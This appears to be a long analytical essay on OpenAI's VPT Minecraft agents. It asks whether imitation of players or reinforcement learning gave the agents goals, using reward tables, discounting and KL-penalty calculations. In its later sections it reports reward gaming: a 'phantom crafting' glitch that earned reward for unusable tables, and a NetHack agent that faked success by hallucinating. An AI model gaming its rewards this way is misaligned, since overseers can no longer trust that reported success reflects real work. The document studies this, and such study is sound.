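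### Telling the model what it intends to do

Baker and colleagues used the 17,000 hours of captioned video to test whether a model could learn to act on players' stated plans, such as chopping trees to make an axe. If so, the researchers could give the model a purpose directly rather than guess one from its behaviour.

The researchers started with the same smaller version of the foundation model that they used for reinforcement learning. They divided the videos into 30-second pieces and collected the captions from each piece, plus the caption line before and the one after. A language model converted this text into a list of 4,096 numbers, which a small added network fed into the policy at every frame. The researchers then trained the policy to predict the player's actions from both the video and the text.

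For the main test, the team gave the model one of seven sentences and let it play for five minutes. The team ran 1,000 games with each sentence.

| Stated intention | What the model did compared with other sentences |
|---|---|
| "I'm going to chop wood" | Collected more oak logs |
| "I'm going to collect seeds" | Collected more wheat seeds |
| "I'm going to collect dirt" | Collected more dirt |
| "I'm going to dig as far as possible" | Collected more dirt |
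| "I'm going to explore" | Travelled farther |
| "I'm going to find water" | Travelled farther |
| "I'm going to make a house" | Showed no clear progress towards a house |

In other trials, the team couldn't get the model to gather flowers or hunt animals.

The sentences that worked all describe things a player can do by repeating a simple action, such as walking, digging or hitting a tree. So the model may have learned to associate the word "wood" with chopping, without treating wood as a goal. Captions would encourage this, because people also talk about what they are already doing. But the failures don't clearly show that the model lacked goals. Gathering flowers and hunting are less common early in the game than collecting wood or dirt, and hunting is much harder. Building a house takes far longer than the 30 seconds that each piece of text covers.

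The model also travelled farther when told to collect seeds, which hints at something more goal-like. Seeds come from grass, which doesn't grow everywhere, and Baker and colleagues think the model sometimes had to walk to a grassy area. If it walked farther only when there was no grass nearby, it was adjusting its behaviour to reach an outcome. If it also walked farther when grass was nearby, the word "seeds" may just have prompted the kind of wandering that players do while collecting them. The team could check this by comparing games that began in grassy areas with games that began in bare ones.

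*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) later tested whether a stated goal also makes VPT take the steps towards it. The goal was a list of numbers summarising a very short video clip, and a second network could produce a similar list from a written instruction. During training, the policy received a summary of a later moment in the same recording as its goal for the frames leading up to that moment. It thus learned which actions tend to lead to which scenes.

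The agent almost never made wooden planks when asked for them in a new game, but it succeeded 70% of the time when the researchers first asked for logs and then for planks. It built a tower in half of its attempts if they first asked it to gather dirt, but hardly ever if they asked only for the tower. The agent clearly had the skills for both steps, but it needed someone else to work out that it should get logs first, which a person who wanted planks would know.

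The one partial exception was that, after more training, the agent sometimes collected logs and then built a small tower when asked only for a tower. Lifshitz and colleagues think this happened because their example clip showed a tower made of logs. It may be an early sign of working towards a more distant result, or the logs in the clip may simply have prompted the agent to chop. They also compared starting networks and found that one already trained with reinforcement learning worked best, so STEVE-1 doesn't show what imitation can do on its own.

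VPT's usual behaviour was also hard to override. Even after the goal training, the agent often ignored its instruction and did what it would have done anyway. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this by exaggerating the difference that the goal made:

$$\text{score}=(1+\lambda)\,f(o,g)-\lambda\,f(o).$$

Here $f(o,g)$ is the network's score for each possible action given the frames $o$ and the goal $g$, and $f(o)$ is its score without a goal. A higher score makes an action more likely. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent uses $f(o,g)$ unchanged. Raising $\lambda$ favours actions that score higher with the goal than without it. At the best values of $\lambda$, about 5 to 7, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as at zero. The goal had evidently been moving the scores in the right direction, but too weakly to change what the agent usually did.

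### Why it made the better pickaxe

Baker and colleagues also tried to direct the captioned model's crafting. They opened a crafting window, supplied various materials and named an item to make, such as a wooden axe. Naming the item had no significant effect on what the model made. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe but had also supplied the materials for a stone one, the model often made the stone pickaxe.

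Baker and colleagues think the model was following the usual order of human play. Players who have stone and an open crafting window generally make a stone pickaxe next, so a network trained to predict players' actions will tend to do the same. The caption had too little influence to change this tendency.

The model could also have made the same choice because it had picked up the players' aim. Players make stone pickaxes because they want better tools than wooden ones, and a model with that aim might pursue it even when a caption specified something worse. The test can't separate the two explanations, because players' desire for better tools made the stone pickaxe the usual next step.

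The habit explanation fits the other results better, though. The captions had no significant effect on the model's crafting in general, whereas an aim of getting better tools would explain only why it ignored requests for worse ones. The foundation model's ordinary play also counts somewhat against such an aim. The captioned model could make a stone pickaxe when it had the materials and the right window open, but the foundation model never got as far as a wooden one in an hour. An agent that wanted better tools should try to get into a position to make them. The comparison is imperfect because the captioned model was a smaller network with extra training, and getting to that window takes other skills.

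Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by setting up a game in which the best tool isn't the one players usually make next. They could give the model diamonds, cobblestone and sticks at the start of a new game, with a crafting table open. Players almost never have diamonds that early, so a model following the usual order should make a stone pickaxe, while one whose goal is to make the best tool should make a diamond pickaxe. The researchers would first need to check that the model can make a diamond pickaxe when it has only diamonds and sticks.

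## How reinforcement learning for a diamond pickaxe changed the agent

When Hafner and colleagues tested the foundation model and the early-game model, neither made even a wooden pickaxe in 1,000 hour-long games. After reinforcement learning, the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute games. Reinforcement learning could have produced this change by giving the agent a goal, strengthening a goal it had picked up from players, or linking skills it already had.

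### How the training worked

Each training game began in a new world with an empty inventory and lasted ten minutes, or 12,000 frames. Dying didn't end the game. A program rewarded the agent for obtaining items on a list. After each batch of games, the training algorithm made the agent more likely to repeat actions that had turned out better than expected and less likely to repeat those that had turned out worse. The updated agent then played another batch. Baker and colleagues ran about 4,000 of these rounds in six days.

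The algorithm checks whether each action turned out better than expected, which requires an estimate of the expected reward. Cloning hadn't provided one because it doesn't involve reward. The team therefore added a *value function*, a single new layer on top of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. They set the layer's weights to zero at first because random weights would have given arbitrary estimates and could have damaged the policy early in training.

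The algorithm, phasic policy gradient, alternates between two phases. The first improves the policy and uses each recorded moment of play at most once. The second improves the reward estimate and uses each moment up to six times, while a penalty keeps the policy's action probabilities roughly unchanged. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that extra passes over the same data help the reward estimate but do little for the policy.

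Reinforcement learning can change what the network represents. The policy and the value function share nearly all of the network, so learning to estimate reward makes the shared part more sensitive to whatever predicts reward, such as an iron pickaxe in the inventory. Cloning only made it sensitive to what predicts a player's next action. But the value function isn't used to choose actions after training, so the network could contain plenty of information about future reward without the agent acting to get it.

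Baker and colleagues give two different totals for the agent's practice: about 1.3 million games and 14 billion frames, and about 1.4 million games and 16.8 billion frames. Only the second pair matches games of 12,000 frames. By either total, the agent played for roughly 200,000 hours, about three times the combined length of the videos used to train the foundation model.

### What earned reward

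| Item | Number that earned reward | Reward for each | Most available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
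| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | no limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | no limit |

The researchers built this list by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe through the items needed to make it. They then added coal, torches and a few spare logs, which they expected a player to find useful. Human purposes therefore entered the training a second time, through the researchers' idea of how a sensible player would approach the task.

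Each bulk item earns a fraction of a point. Twenty planks together earn one point, the same as a single crafting table, so the agent has less reason to keep making planks when it could make a table.

The items before diamonds add up to 24 points, so an agent could score well without finding a diamond. The finished agent averaged about 25 points and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games. If it made one pickaxe in each of those games, pickaxes contributed 0.2 points to the average, less than 1% of the reward.

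### How far ahead the reward reached

Like most reinforcement learning, this training counted later rewards for less than earlier ones. From any moment $t$, the algorithm tries to increase

$$\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k},\qquad \gamma=0.999,$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward received $k$ steps later. A reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds, counts for $0.999^{1000}$, about 37% of its full value. One that is 12,000 steps away, at the end of the game, counts for about 0.0006%.

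The next table applies this to the start of a game. The tool times are the contractors' medians, and the log figure applies to an agent already facing a tree.

| Item | Full reward | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One log | 0.125 | 60 | 0.12 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 970 | 0.38 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1,390 | 0.25 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 2,790 | 0.06 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | 12,000 | 0.00005 |

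A diamond pickaxe earns 64 times as much reward as a log, but training discounts later rewards so steeply that, at the start of the game, the nearest log counts for about 2,400 times as much as a pickaxe made in the last second. The rewards for early items therefore drove the agent's early choices, and training gave it almost no incentive to chop trees for the sake of a diamond pickaxe. Each item's reward mainly affected what the agent did in the minute or two before getting it.

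The algorithm assigns credit over an even shorter timescale. It credits an action based on how much later outcomes differ from the value function's estimates, and weights a difference $k$ steps later by $(0.999\times0.95)^k$, which falls to about 35% after one second. An action with a more distant payoff gets credit mainly by leading to a situation to which the value function already assigns a high value. For example, the agent can learn to collect wood for a crafting table much more easily once the value function predicts more reward when the agent has wood.

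This limits the goals the policy could have learned from the rewards but doesn't rule out longer-range goals from another source. If cloning had already given the policy a tendency to work towards better tools, rewards for logs and crafting tables could have strengthened that tendency, because pursuing better tools also involves getting those items.

### Staying close to human play

Reinforcement learning often includes a small bonus for acting randomly, which keeps an agent trying different actions until it finds which ones earn reward. This works in simple games, but in Minecraft random key presses almost never produce even one log. OpenAI reasoned that imitating people would be a much better way to explore.

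Baker and colleagues therefore replaced the bonus with a *KL penalty*, which charges the agent for moving away from a frozen copy of the policy it started with:

$$\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pretrained}},\pi)=\rho\sum_a \pi_{\text{pretrained}}(a\mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(a\mid h)}{\pi(a\mid h)}.$$

Here $h$ is what the agent has seen so far, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the agent has no evidence that one action will earn more reward than another, the penalty makes it favour what a player would probably do.

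Suppose the frozen policy gives the agent a 10% chance of opening a furnace when it stands at one. If training lowers the chance to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.14. At 0.1% it is 0.37, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The penalty is therefore very large if the agent abandons something that players sometimes do, but small if it gains a small chance of doing something players never do.

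Hafner and colleagues measured the divergence in the opposite direction for their later agent. In that direction, the penalty for abandoning the furnace completely would be only 0.11, while the penalty for giving any probability to an action that the frozen policy never takes would be infinite. VPT's penalty was therefore unusually good at preserving rare skills.

If the penalty is too strong, the agent can't adapt to the rewards, and if it is too weak, the agent loses skills. The team started with $\rho=0.2$ and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training. After 4,000 rounds,

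$$0.2\times0.9995^{4000}\approx0.027.$$

By then the agent could depart much further from human play when doing so earned more reward. But the penalty for departing never disappeared, and it applied whether or not the human behaviour was useful. A human-like habit could therefore remain in the finished agent because of the penalty, without serving any goal.

### Four runs

The team compared four ways of training an agent on these rewards.

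| Starting network | KL penalty | Average reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No, used a bonus for randomness | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Up to furnaces and iron ore |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | All items, including diamond pickaxes |
| Early-game model | No | At most about 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

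The agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. It occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, a slow method that requires no wood. The same rewards therefore had very different effects depending on what the network had learned beforehand.

The run that started from the foundation model collected iron ore but never learned to smelt it into ingots. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials, so the agent rarely or never discovered that smelting earned reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead attributes the failure to a loophole that gave the agent reward for items it hadn't really made. It also describes the run as failing before the agent made its first pickaxe, which is hard to reconcile with the iron ore, because mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe.

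In a preliminary trial with somewhat different settings, the team compared the early-game model with the one trained on house-building recordings. The house-building model was already better at making tools and earned reward faster at first. After about 800,000 games, the early-game model slightly overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron. The team ran each experiment only once, so small differences could be chance.

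The best of the four runs produced the diamond-pickaxe agent. The team compared its success rates with those of contractors who had the task of making a diamond pickaxe:

| Item | Diamond-pickaxe agent | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The contractors had 20 minutes. Their figures seem to count only items they got in the first ten, which would make the comparison fair, but Ryu and colleagues take the 15% for diamonds to cover the full 20 minutes. If they are right, the agent matched or beat the contractors at getting items up to diamonds in half the time.

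The agent's advantage came from the early stages. The agent and the contractors each got a diamond in about a quarter of the games in which they had an iron pickaxe. Once they had diamonds, the contractors crafted a diamond pickaxe in about four games out of five, compared with about one in eight for the agent.

A person who wants a diamond pickaxe and has enough diamonds will normally make one. The agent's failure to make one would make sense if it had learned to seek diamonds for their own sake, since it earned reward for every diamond, without limit. However, it may often have found fewer than the three diamonds it needed, or run out of time. It also had little practice at crafting the pickaxe, which it could learn only in the few games where it already had the materials.

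### Why the run without the penalty stalled

Without the KL penalty, the early-game model got better at collecting the four items it could already obtain, then stopped improving after about 100,000 games. Baker and colleagues think it forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was still learning to collect wood.

Research on other games supports this explanation. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can already play the later levels of a game but has to practise the first level to reach them. This practice changes weights that the later levels depend on, so the agent may have lost the skills it needs by the time it reaches those levels.

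Researchers tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms full of traps, with a network trained to play from Room 7 onwards. When they then trained it on the whole game, its success in Room 7 fell considerably before it started reaching that room in normal play, and never fully recovered. Its success stayed steady when they had it rehearse its original behaviour in the later rooms.

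Researchers started with an agent trained to imitate a rule-based computer player in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent scored about 5,000 points, and ordinary reinforcement learning lowered its score. When they added a penalty of the same form as VPT's to the reinforcement learning, the agent scored over 10,000.

Such a penalty applies only in situations that the agent visits during training. NetHack, for example, has a puzzle deep in its dungeon in which the player pushes boxes into place. The agent didn't get that far early in training, so the penalty was not very effective at preserving the clone's ability to solve the puzzle. Rehearsing the expert's solutions worked better.

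This could also explain why VPT's foundation-model run never smelted iron. Early in training, the agent never stood at a furnace with iron ore, so the penalty couldn't directly preserve its behaviour there. The foundation model might have started with a small but usable chance of smelting and lost it before the agent needed it. The team could have tested this by putting saved versions of the agent at a furnace with ore and fuel and measuring how often each one smelted.

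The KL penalty also wasn't the only difference between the runs with and without it. At the normal learning rate, the agent without the penalty didn't learn to collect logs. The team tried five learning rates and used the best, about one-seventh of the normal rate. This run also seems to have had no bonus for randomness, so it may have stalled partly because nothing encouraged it to explore. A run with that bonus but no KL penalty would help to show how much of the stall came from poor exploration and how much from forgetting.

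Even so, the agent with the penalty got much further than the one without it, though both had the same starting network and the same rewards. Something learned from players must have helped, but the penalty would have preserved both their goals and their habits, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered.

Even if the players and the finished agent share a skill, the agent may not have inherited it from them. In a test with a simulated robot arm, Wołczyk and colleagues found that an agent forgot how to push an object round a wall and later relearned the task in a different way.

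### A new goal, an inherited goal or linked skills

Perhaps reinforcement learning gave a goal to a policy that had none. This would explain why the agent's play follows the reward list so closely, and why it made iron pickaxes more often than the contractors did. Some of its behaviour also looks like using means to an end. It returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier, and when it moved on to iron tools, it burned wooden pickaxes, which were more useful as fuel once it had collected the point for them.

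But players also burn old tools, so the agent may have learned this habit from the videos. Later probes of the finished agent offer some evidence on this. The run from random weights shows that the rewards couldn't produce this behaviour on their own. If the agent's goal was new, it still depended on what cloning had taught, even if that was only a set of habits that led to the first rewards.

Another possibility is that the cloned policy had absorbed many players' goals and that the rewards selected one of them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a mathematical account of language-model training that fits this idea. They show that the best policy under such a penalty is

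$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

For a language model, $x$ is a piece of text, but here it would be a whole game. $\pi_0(x)$ is the game's probability under the original policy, $r(x)$ is its total reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a proof for whole sequences of states.

Suppose that 5% of the original policy's games include a crafting table, that these games earn one extra point, and that $\beta=0.2$. The formula raises their share to 89%. If those games mostly come from imitating players who want tools, training has in effect selected that goal. Games that were impossible under the original policy remain impossible, so under this formula training can only change the probabilities of games the policy could already produce.

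The formula fits VPT only loosely. Korbak and colleagues measure the KL divergence in the direction that forbids new behaviour, while VPT's penalty allows it. VPT's penalty also shrank during training. The formula also treats the whole game as the policy's choice, but an agent can't choose to start near diamonds.

The formula can raise even a tiny probability a long way if the reward is large enough, but in practice an agent learns only from the games it plays. A course of play with a one-in-a-million chance would have come up about once in all of VPT's practice. The early-game model never made a wooden pickaxe in Hafner and colleagues' tests, so it probably had no existing tendency to pursue a diamond pickaxe from start to finish. Rewards could more easily have selected shorter-term goals, such as getting the next tool.

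The remaining explanation is that reinforcement learning linked skills the agent already had. Cloning taught the agent to chop, craft and mine in suitable situations, but it rarely did these things in a useful order. Each reward then strengthened the behaviour that usually led to the next item. This explains why the agent made little progress once later skills were lost, and why the run from the foundation model stopped at a step the model was unlikely to take. The rewards for individual items and the discounting, which gave little weight to distant rewards, would both favour this kind of learning.

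Newer Minecraft agents show that linking skills can matter a lot. Mirror, a system by Ryu and colleagues, has a network that turns a video model's predictions into actions. This network can learn by practising, without rewards or recorded human actions. Trained this way, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of hour-long games and an iron one in 15.6%. A separate program chose the next item to get and passed it to the video model, and Ryu and colleagues say Mirror couldn't have managed such a long task without that program. VPT's item rewards may have had a similar effect during training, by teaching the agent which step to take in each situation.

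Reinforcement learning can also make individual steps more reliable. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that was still clumsy with menus after imitation training, because small cursor errors could spoil a whole sequence of actions. Its developers used reinforcement learning to correct this, since such failures add up over a long task.

Results from Hafner and colleagues' agent suggest that reinforcement learning need not change much of a network. They kept the main network fixed during this training and adjusted only the small parts that choose actions and estimate reward. Training the whole network brought only small further gains. The agent mostly put what it had already learned to new use, but its earlier training, unlike VPT's, had included predicting rewards and following step labels.

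The simplest explanation of the four runs is that training linked skills together, because this doesn't require the cloned policy to have had any long-range goal. But the training results fit either of two kinds of link: habits, such as opening the crafting window whenever there is wood in the inventory, or a series of brief goals, each replaced by the next once the agent has the item.

### An experiment that could decide

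The VPT team rewarded every step towards the pickaxe, so the results can't show whether imitating players would have led the agent to carry on without reward. Researchers could test this by rewarding the agent only for collecting an item that players gather for a particular purpose, then checking whether it goes on to use the item for that purpose.

OpenAI's contractors recorded both house-building and attempts to make a diamond pickaxe. House-builders often use sand, while players making iron tools have more use for coal. Researchers could train one clone on both sets of recordings, then reward one copy of it only for collecting sand and another only for collecting coal. They could then start both copies in identical worlds with the same inventory, including plenty of sand, coal, wood and stone, and compare what the copies do.

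| What reinforcement learning did | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Selected a goal inherited from players | The sand copy builds more, and the coal copy makes more iron tools |
| Gave the agent a new goal | Each copy looks for more of its own item, even by unfamiliar routes |
| Strengthened a habit | Each copy repeats its usual way of collecting its item when the scene allows, and otherwise the two act alike |

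Neither copy earned reward for building or toolmaking, so only inherited goals would readily explain a difference in either. Both copies would need to start with the same inventory, because having sand could otherwise prompt one to build by habit. They would also need to rehearse the original recordings during training, so that the coal copy didn't build less simply because it had forgotten how.

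Sand and coal are much easier to get than diamonds, so this should take far less practice than the original training. OpenAI has released its contractor recordings, the trained networks and the game environment, which would give other researchers most of what they need to try it.

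## Where the reward and the players' purposes came apart

Players make a crafting table so that they can use it, but OpenAI's reward program credited the agent just for having one. In ordinary play, an agent that has a table can also use it, so a table in the inventory doesn't show whether the agent wants to use it or just to have it. A glitch in the game let the agent collect the reward with a table that didn't work. If cloning had given the agent the players' reason for making tables, it should have gone on to make one that worked.

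### Phantom crafting

The story comes from *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising AI behaviour that Aaron Dharna and colleagues, including Jeff Clune, published in August 2026. Clune had also worked on VPT.

In Minecraft's crafting screen, a player normally clicks an item in the recipe book, the game moves the ingredients into a grid, and the player picks up the finished item. But if the player closes the inventory before the ingredients reach the grid, the item can appear in the inventory anyway. This uses no materials and doesn't count as crafting, and the player can't use the item. The reward program still treated the item as obtained.

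The agent that started from the foundation model learned to collect the reward for a crafting table without having a working one, so it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe. The agent that started from the early-game model didn't do this. Dharna and colleagues call the trick phantom crafting but don't report how often it happened.

The program rewarded only one crafting table per game. If the fake table used up that reward, as seems likely, a real one would have earned the agent nothing until it used the table to make a pickaxe, which takes proficient players about 420 more actions. An inherited wish for tools would have been especially useful here, because it would have given the agent a reason to make a real table without an immediate reward.

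Imitation probably helped the agent find the glitch. A network pressing random keys would hardly ever open the recipe book and choose an item, but the cloned network was trained on players doing this. The trick is to start crafting as usual and stop early, so it consists of actions that players often take. The KL penalty compares the agent with the cloned policy one action at a time, so it may have done little to discourage the trick.

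Something similar happened in the dungeon game NetHack, where researchers trained an agent on rewards based on a language model's ratings of apparent progress. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent succeeded in 40% of games by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations that made nearby monsters keep changing their appearance. When one looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. Earlier agents hadn't found this loophole. Dharna and colleagues conclude that knowledge drawn from people can make an agent better at exploiting a faulty reward.

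### What the fake table shows about purpose

Phantom crafting is weaker evidence against an inherited purpose than it first appears. The agent sees only the screen, where a fake table in the inventory presumably looks like a real one. An agent that wanted a table for making tools could think it had one until it tried to place it. Its detailed memory lasts only a few seconds, so it might soon forget that the attempt had failed.

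The foundation model could also have started with a weak goal of getting tools and lost it during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that tends to come before a reward, including closing the inventory too soon. The trained agent's behaviour shows that no inherited goal was strong enough to prevent the trick, but it doesn't show that the foundation model had no such goal at the start.

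Neither team has published what the agent did with its first few fake tables, which would be more informative than its later behaviour. If it tried to place one, failed and then gathered wood for another, it was probably trying to get a table it could use. If it moved on as though the job were done, the players' reason for making tables probably had little influence on it.

### Why the early-game agent didn't do it

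According to Dharna and colleagues, the VPT researchers attributed this to the early-game model's stronger tendency to craft properly. That model had extra training on the first minutes of new worlds, when players often make tables and simple tools. Dharna and colleagues add that once an agent regularly reaches later items, it learns that a fake table doesn't help, because it can't make a pickaxe with one.

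Baker and colleagues found that the extra videos raised the early-game model's total crafting to 5.5 times the foundation model's rate. But real crafting was still rare. The model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model, which was still only about one every two hours. Dharna and colleagues also describe this model as trained only on the first few minutes of play, but it started as the foundation model, so it had already learned from any careless crafting in the full set of videos.

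If a stronger crafting habit protects a model, the one trained on house-building recordings should have been the safest, since it made by far the most crafting tables. Its early lead in the VPT team's preliminary reinforcement-learning trial fits this explanation, but counting the fake items from all three starting points would be a much better test.

Faking a table could have made the agent miss later rewards. The items from the wooden pickaxe to the iron pickaxe were worth up to 20 points in total, compared with one point for the table. But these rewards could influence the agent only after it started earning some of them, and the early-game model made no pickaxes before reinforcement learning. The later rewards therefore don't explain why the agent didn't learn the trick in the first place, though they could have led it to abandon the trick.

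Faking a table also needn't lower an agent's total reward. An agent that cared only about reward could fake a table for the quick point, then make a real one and go on to the pickaxes. The fake lowers the total only if it replaces a real table, perhaps because the agent can't tell them apart or because nothing rewards it for making a second table.

The two explanations account for the result better together. If each agent could discover either the glitch or a real pickaxe first, more frequent crafting would give the early-game agent a better chance of finding the pickaxe, and the later rewards would then strengthen real crafting. With only one run of each agent, luck could also have decided the outcome.

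This account holds whether or not the early-game model wants tools. Players who have just entered a new world usually want tools, so training on their videos could have strengthened a purpose as well as a habit. One way to check would be to give the early-game model a fake crafting table and some planks before any reinforcement learning, and give an identical copy a working table and the same planks. If the model wants tools, it should make a replacement more often when its table is fake.

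### Two accounts of the foundation-model run

The 2022 and 2026 papers disagree about how far the agent that started from the foundation model got:

| | How far the agent got | Suggested reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, 2022 | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but didn't smelt iron | The foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron |
| *AI Finds A Way*, 2026 | Failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe | Phantom crafting |

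These two descriptions can't both be true of the same run. Some of the crafted items in the 2022 results could have been fake, but the iron ore couldn't have been, because the agent had to mine it with a working stone pickaxe.

The rewards also support the 2022 account. That run averaged about 13 points, but everything from logs to furnaces was worth only 8 in total, and torches added at most 2. Unless the agent was also faking iron items, which neither paper suggests, about 3 points must have come from coal and iron ore, which both require a pickaxe to mine.

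The 2022 paper is probably the better source on the published run, since the team wrote it at the time and plotted how often the agent obtained each item. The later paper also says the VPT researchers used reinforcement learning for tasks such as building a house and running a farm, while the 2022 paper reports it only for the diamond pickaxe. Still, the later paper's description of the glitch is specific, and Clune's involvement makes it more credible. The papers may describe different runs, but neither says so. If they do, phantom crafting happened during the project but doesn't explain why the published run stopped at smelting.

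### Unused coal and torches

The VPT agent that learned to make diamond pickaxes gives subtler evidence about whether it shared players' purposes. Baker and colleagues rewarded it for collecting coal because players burn coal to smelt iron and use it to make torches. They rewarded torches because these light up caves and stop monsters from appearing nearby. They also rewarded eight logs, although making everything on the reward list takes only five, because spare wood can serve as fuel or replace a lost crafting table. They report that the trained agent rarely burned the coal, placed the torches or collected the extra logs.

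Leaving the coal unburned may have been sensible. One piece of coal and a stick make four torches, which together earned half a point, so burning coal could lose reward. The agent sometimes burned wooden pickaxes it no longer needed. A person aiming for a diamond pickaxe might do the same.

Skipping the extra logs could also pay, even though each one earned an eighth of a point. Chopping three more logs takes about 180 actions and delays everything else. With the discounting that the team used, the logs' immediate value is

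$$\tfrac18\,(0.999^{60}+0.999^{120}+0.999^{180})\approx0.33,$$

while the delay reduces the value of all later rewards by $1-0.999^{180}$, or about 16%. The extra logs are therefore worth collecting only if the agent expects less than about two points from the rest of the game, counting later points for less. A fast agent could expect more than that from planks, sticks, a table and a wooden pickaxe alone. So the agent had a reason to hurry, although the training rewards alone don't show that it made any such calculation.

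The torches are stronger evidence because placing one doesn't take away the reward for making it. The agent could have earned the full reward and still lit its tunnels. Players who make torches to see in a cave or keep monsters away normally place them. The agent apparently kept the rewarded step of making torches and mostly left out the unrewarded step of placing them.

Torches may have been less useful to the agent than to a human player. The team had set the game brighter than its default, games lasted only ten minutes, and dying cost the agent all its items but didn't end the game. The agent may also never have learned to place torches, in which case reinforcement learning had no such habit to remove. The early-game videos covered only the first five minutes of play, when many players haven't yet mined any coal.

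### Going back to the crafting table

Some human-like foresight did survive, including where the rewards were misleading. After making a wooden pickaxe, a player can spend a few seconds picking up the crafting table, which makes it easier to craft a stone pickaxe once they have enough stone. But the quickest way to earn the reward for stone is to leave the table behind and start digging immediately. Baker and colleagues call this reward *deceptive* because the quickest way to get one item makes the next harder to get.

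If picking up the table takes three seconds, the delay reduces the value of the stone reward by about 6%. Carrying the table helps later, when the agent can make a stone pickaxe without searching for a table or building another. Proficient players take about 70 seconds to get from wooden tools to stone ones, so an agent learning by trial and error could easily learn to dig before it discovers why it should carry the table.

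Cloning gave the agent a useful start here. Dharna and colleagues say the cloned policy often helped with misleading rewards because people consider later needs, for example by not leaving a crafting table behind. The VPT team also saw the finished agent return to tables it had placed earlier. If the tables were out of sight when the agent turned back, this is harder to explain as a simple reaction to seeing them.

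However, the rewards also favoured returning to a crafting table, because the agent needed one to make stone and iron tools. Placing a torch can look like foresight too, but it did not lead directly to more reward. The agent's behaviour therefore followed the rewards more closely than the players' purposes. The agent could still have inherited a purpose from players and kept it because it happened to earn reward.

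### The Pac-Man argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that reinforcement learning will remove an imitated trait that reduces reward. His example is an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts, then trains to increase its score. Eating a special pellet lets the player eat the ghosts for extra points, so Byrnes expects the agent to "rapidly stop being nice to the ghosts".

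He gave this example in a discussion of *Alignment proposal*, a 2025 post by Cole Wyeth. Wyeth assumes that a system trained purely to imitate people would probably be safe. Byrnes replied that such a system couldn't keep learning as people do, and that adding another learning method to fix this would undermine the reason for thinking it safe. Wyeth answered that he didn't want to add another objective and hoped better imitation would also capture how people learn. That would avoid the Pac-Man problem, but Byrnes doubts that imitation can capture this kind of learning.

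In a discussion of his 2026 post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes extended the argument to systems that keep learning for a very long time. He expects such systems to need an objective for judging which new ideas to keep, and thinks learning from this objective would gradually dilute any niceness that came from imitation. One commenter was more optimistic and suggested that developers could keep training the system to have a good character as it learned. In Pac-Man, this would mean continuing to show the agent kind players while also training it on the score.

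Phantom crafting resembles Byrnes's Pac-Man example, since players make working tables while the agent was rewarded for fake ones. But it is a weaker case, because nobody has shown that the foundation model had the players' purpose to begin with, whereas Byrnes assumes that his imitator starts out kind.

A lasting KL penalty could discourage the agent from eating ghosts. Suppose the original imitator eats a ghost on only 0.1% of its chances. The table shows the penalty, before multiplying by its strength, if later training raises that rate. As in the furnace example, VPT's version mainly penalises dropping old behaviour, while the reverse version mainly penalises adding new behaviour.

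| New chance of eating the ghost | VPT's version | Reverse version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 90% | 2.29 | 5.89 |

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes the reverse version, which is common in language-model training, as a reasonable attempt to prevent catastrophic behaviour. This version gives much stronger protection here because being kind means *not* doing something. With either version, the agent will still start eating ghosts if the extra points outweigh the penalty.

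Baker and colleagues deliberately made VPT's penalty fade so that the agent could eventually maximise reward, however far that took it from human play. VPT therefore doesn't show whether a lasting penalty would work. A constant penalty would have better tested whether human traits can last, though the agent might also have collected fewer diamonds.

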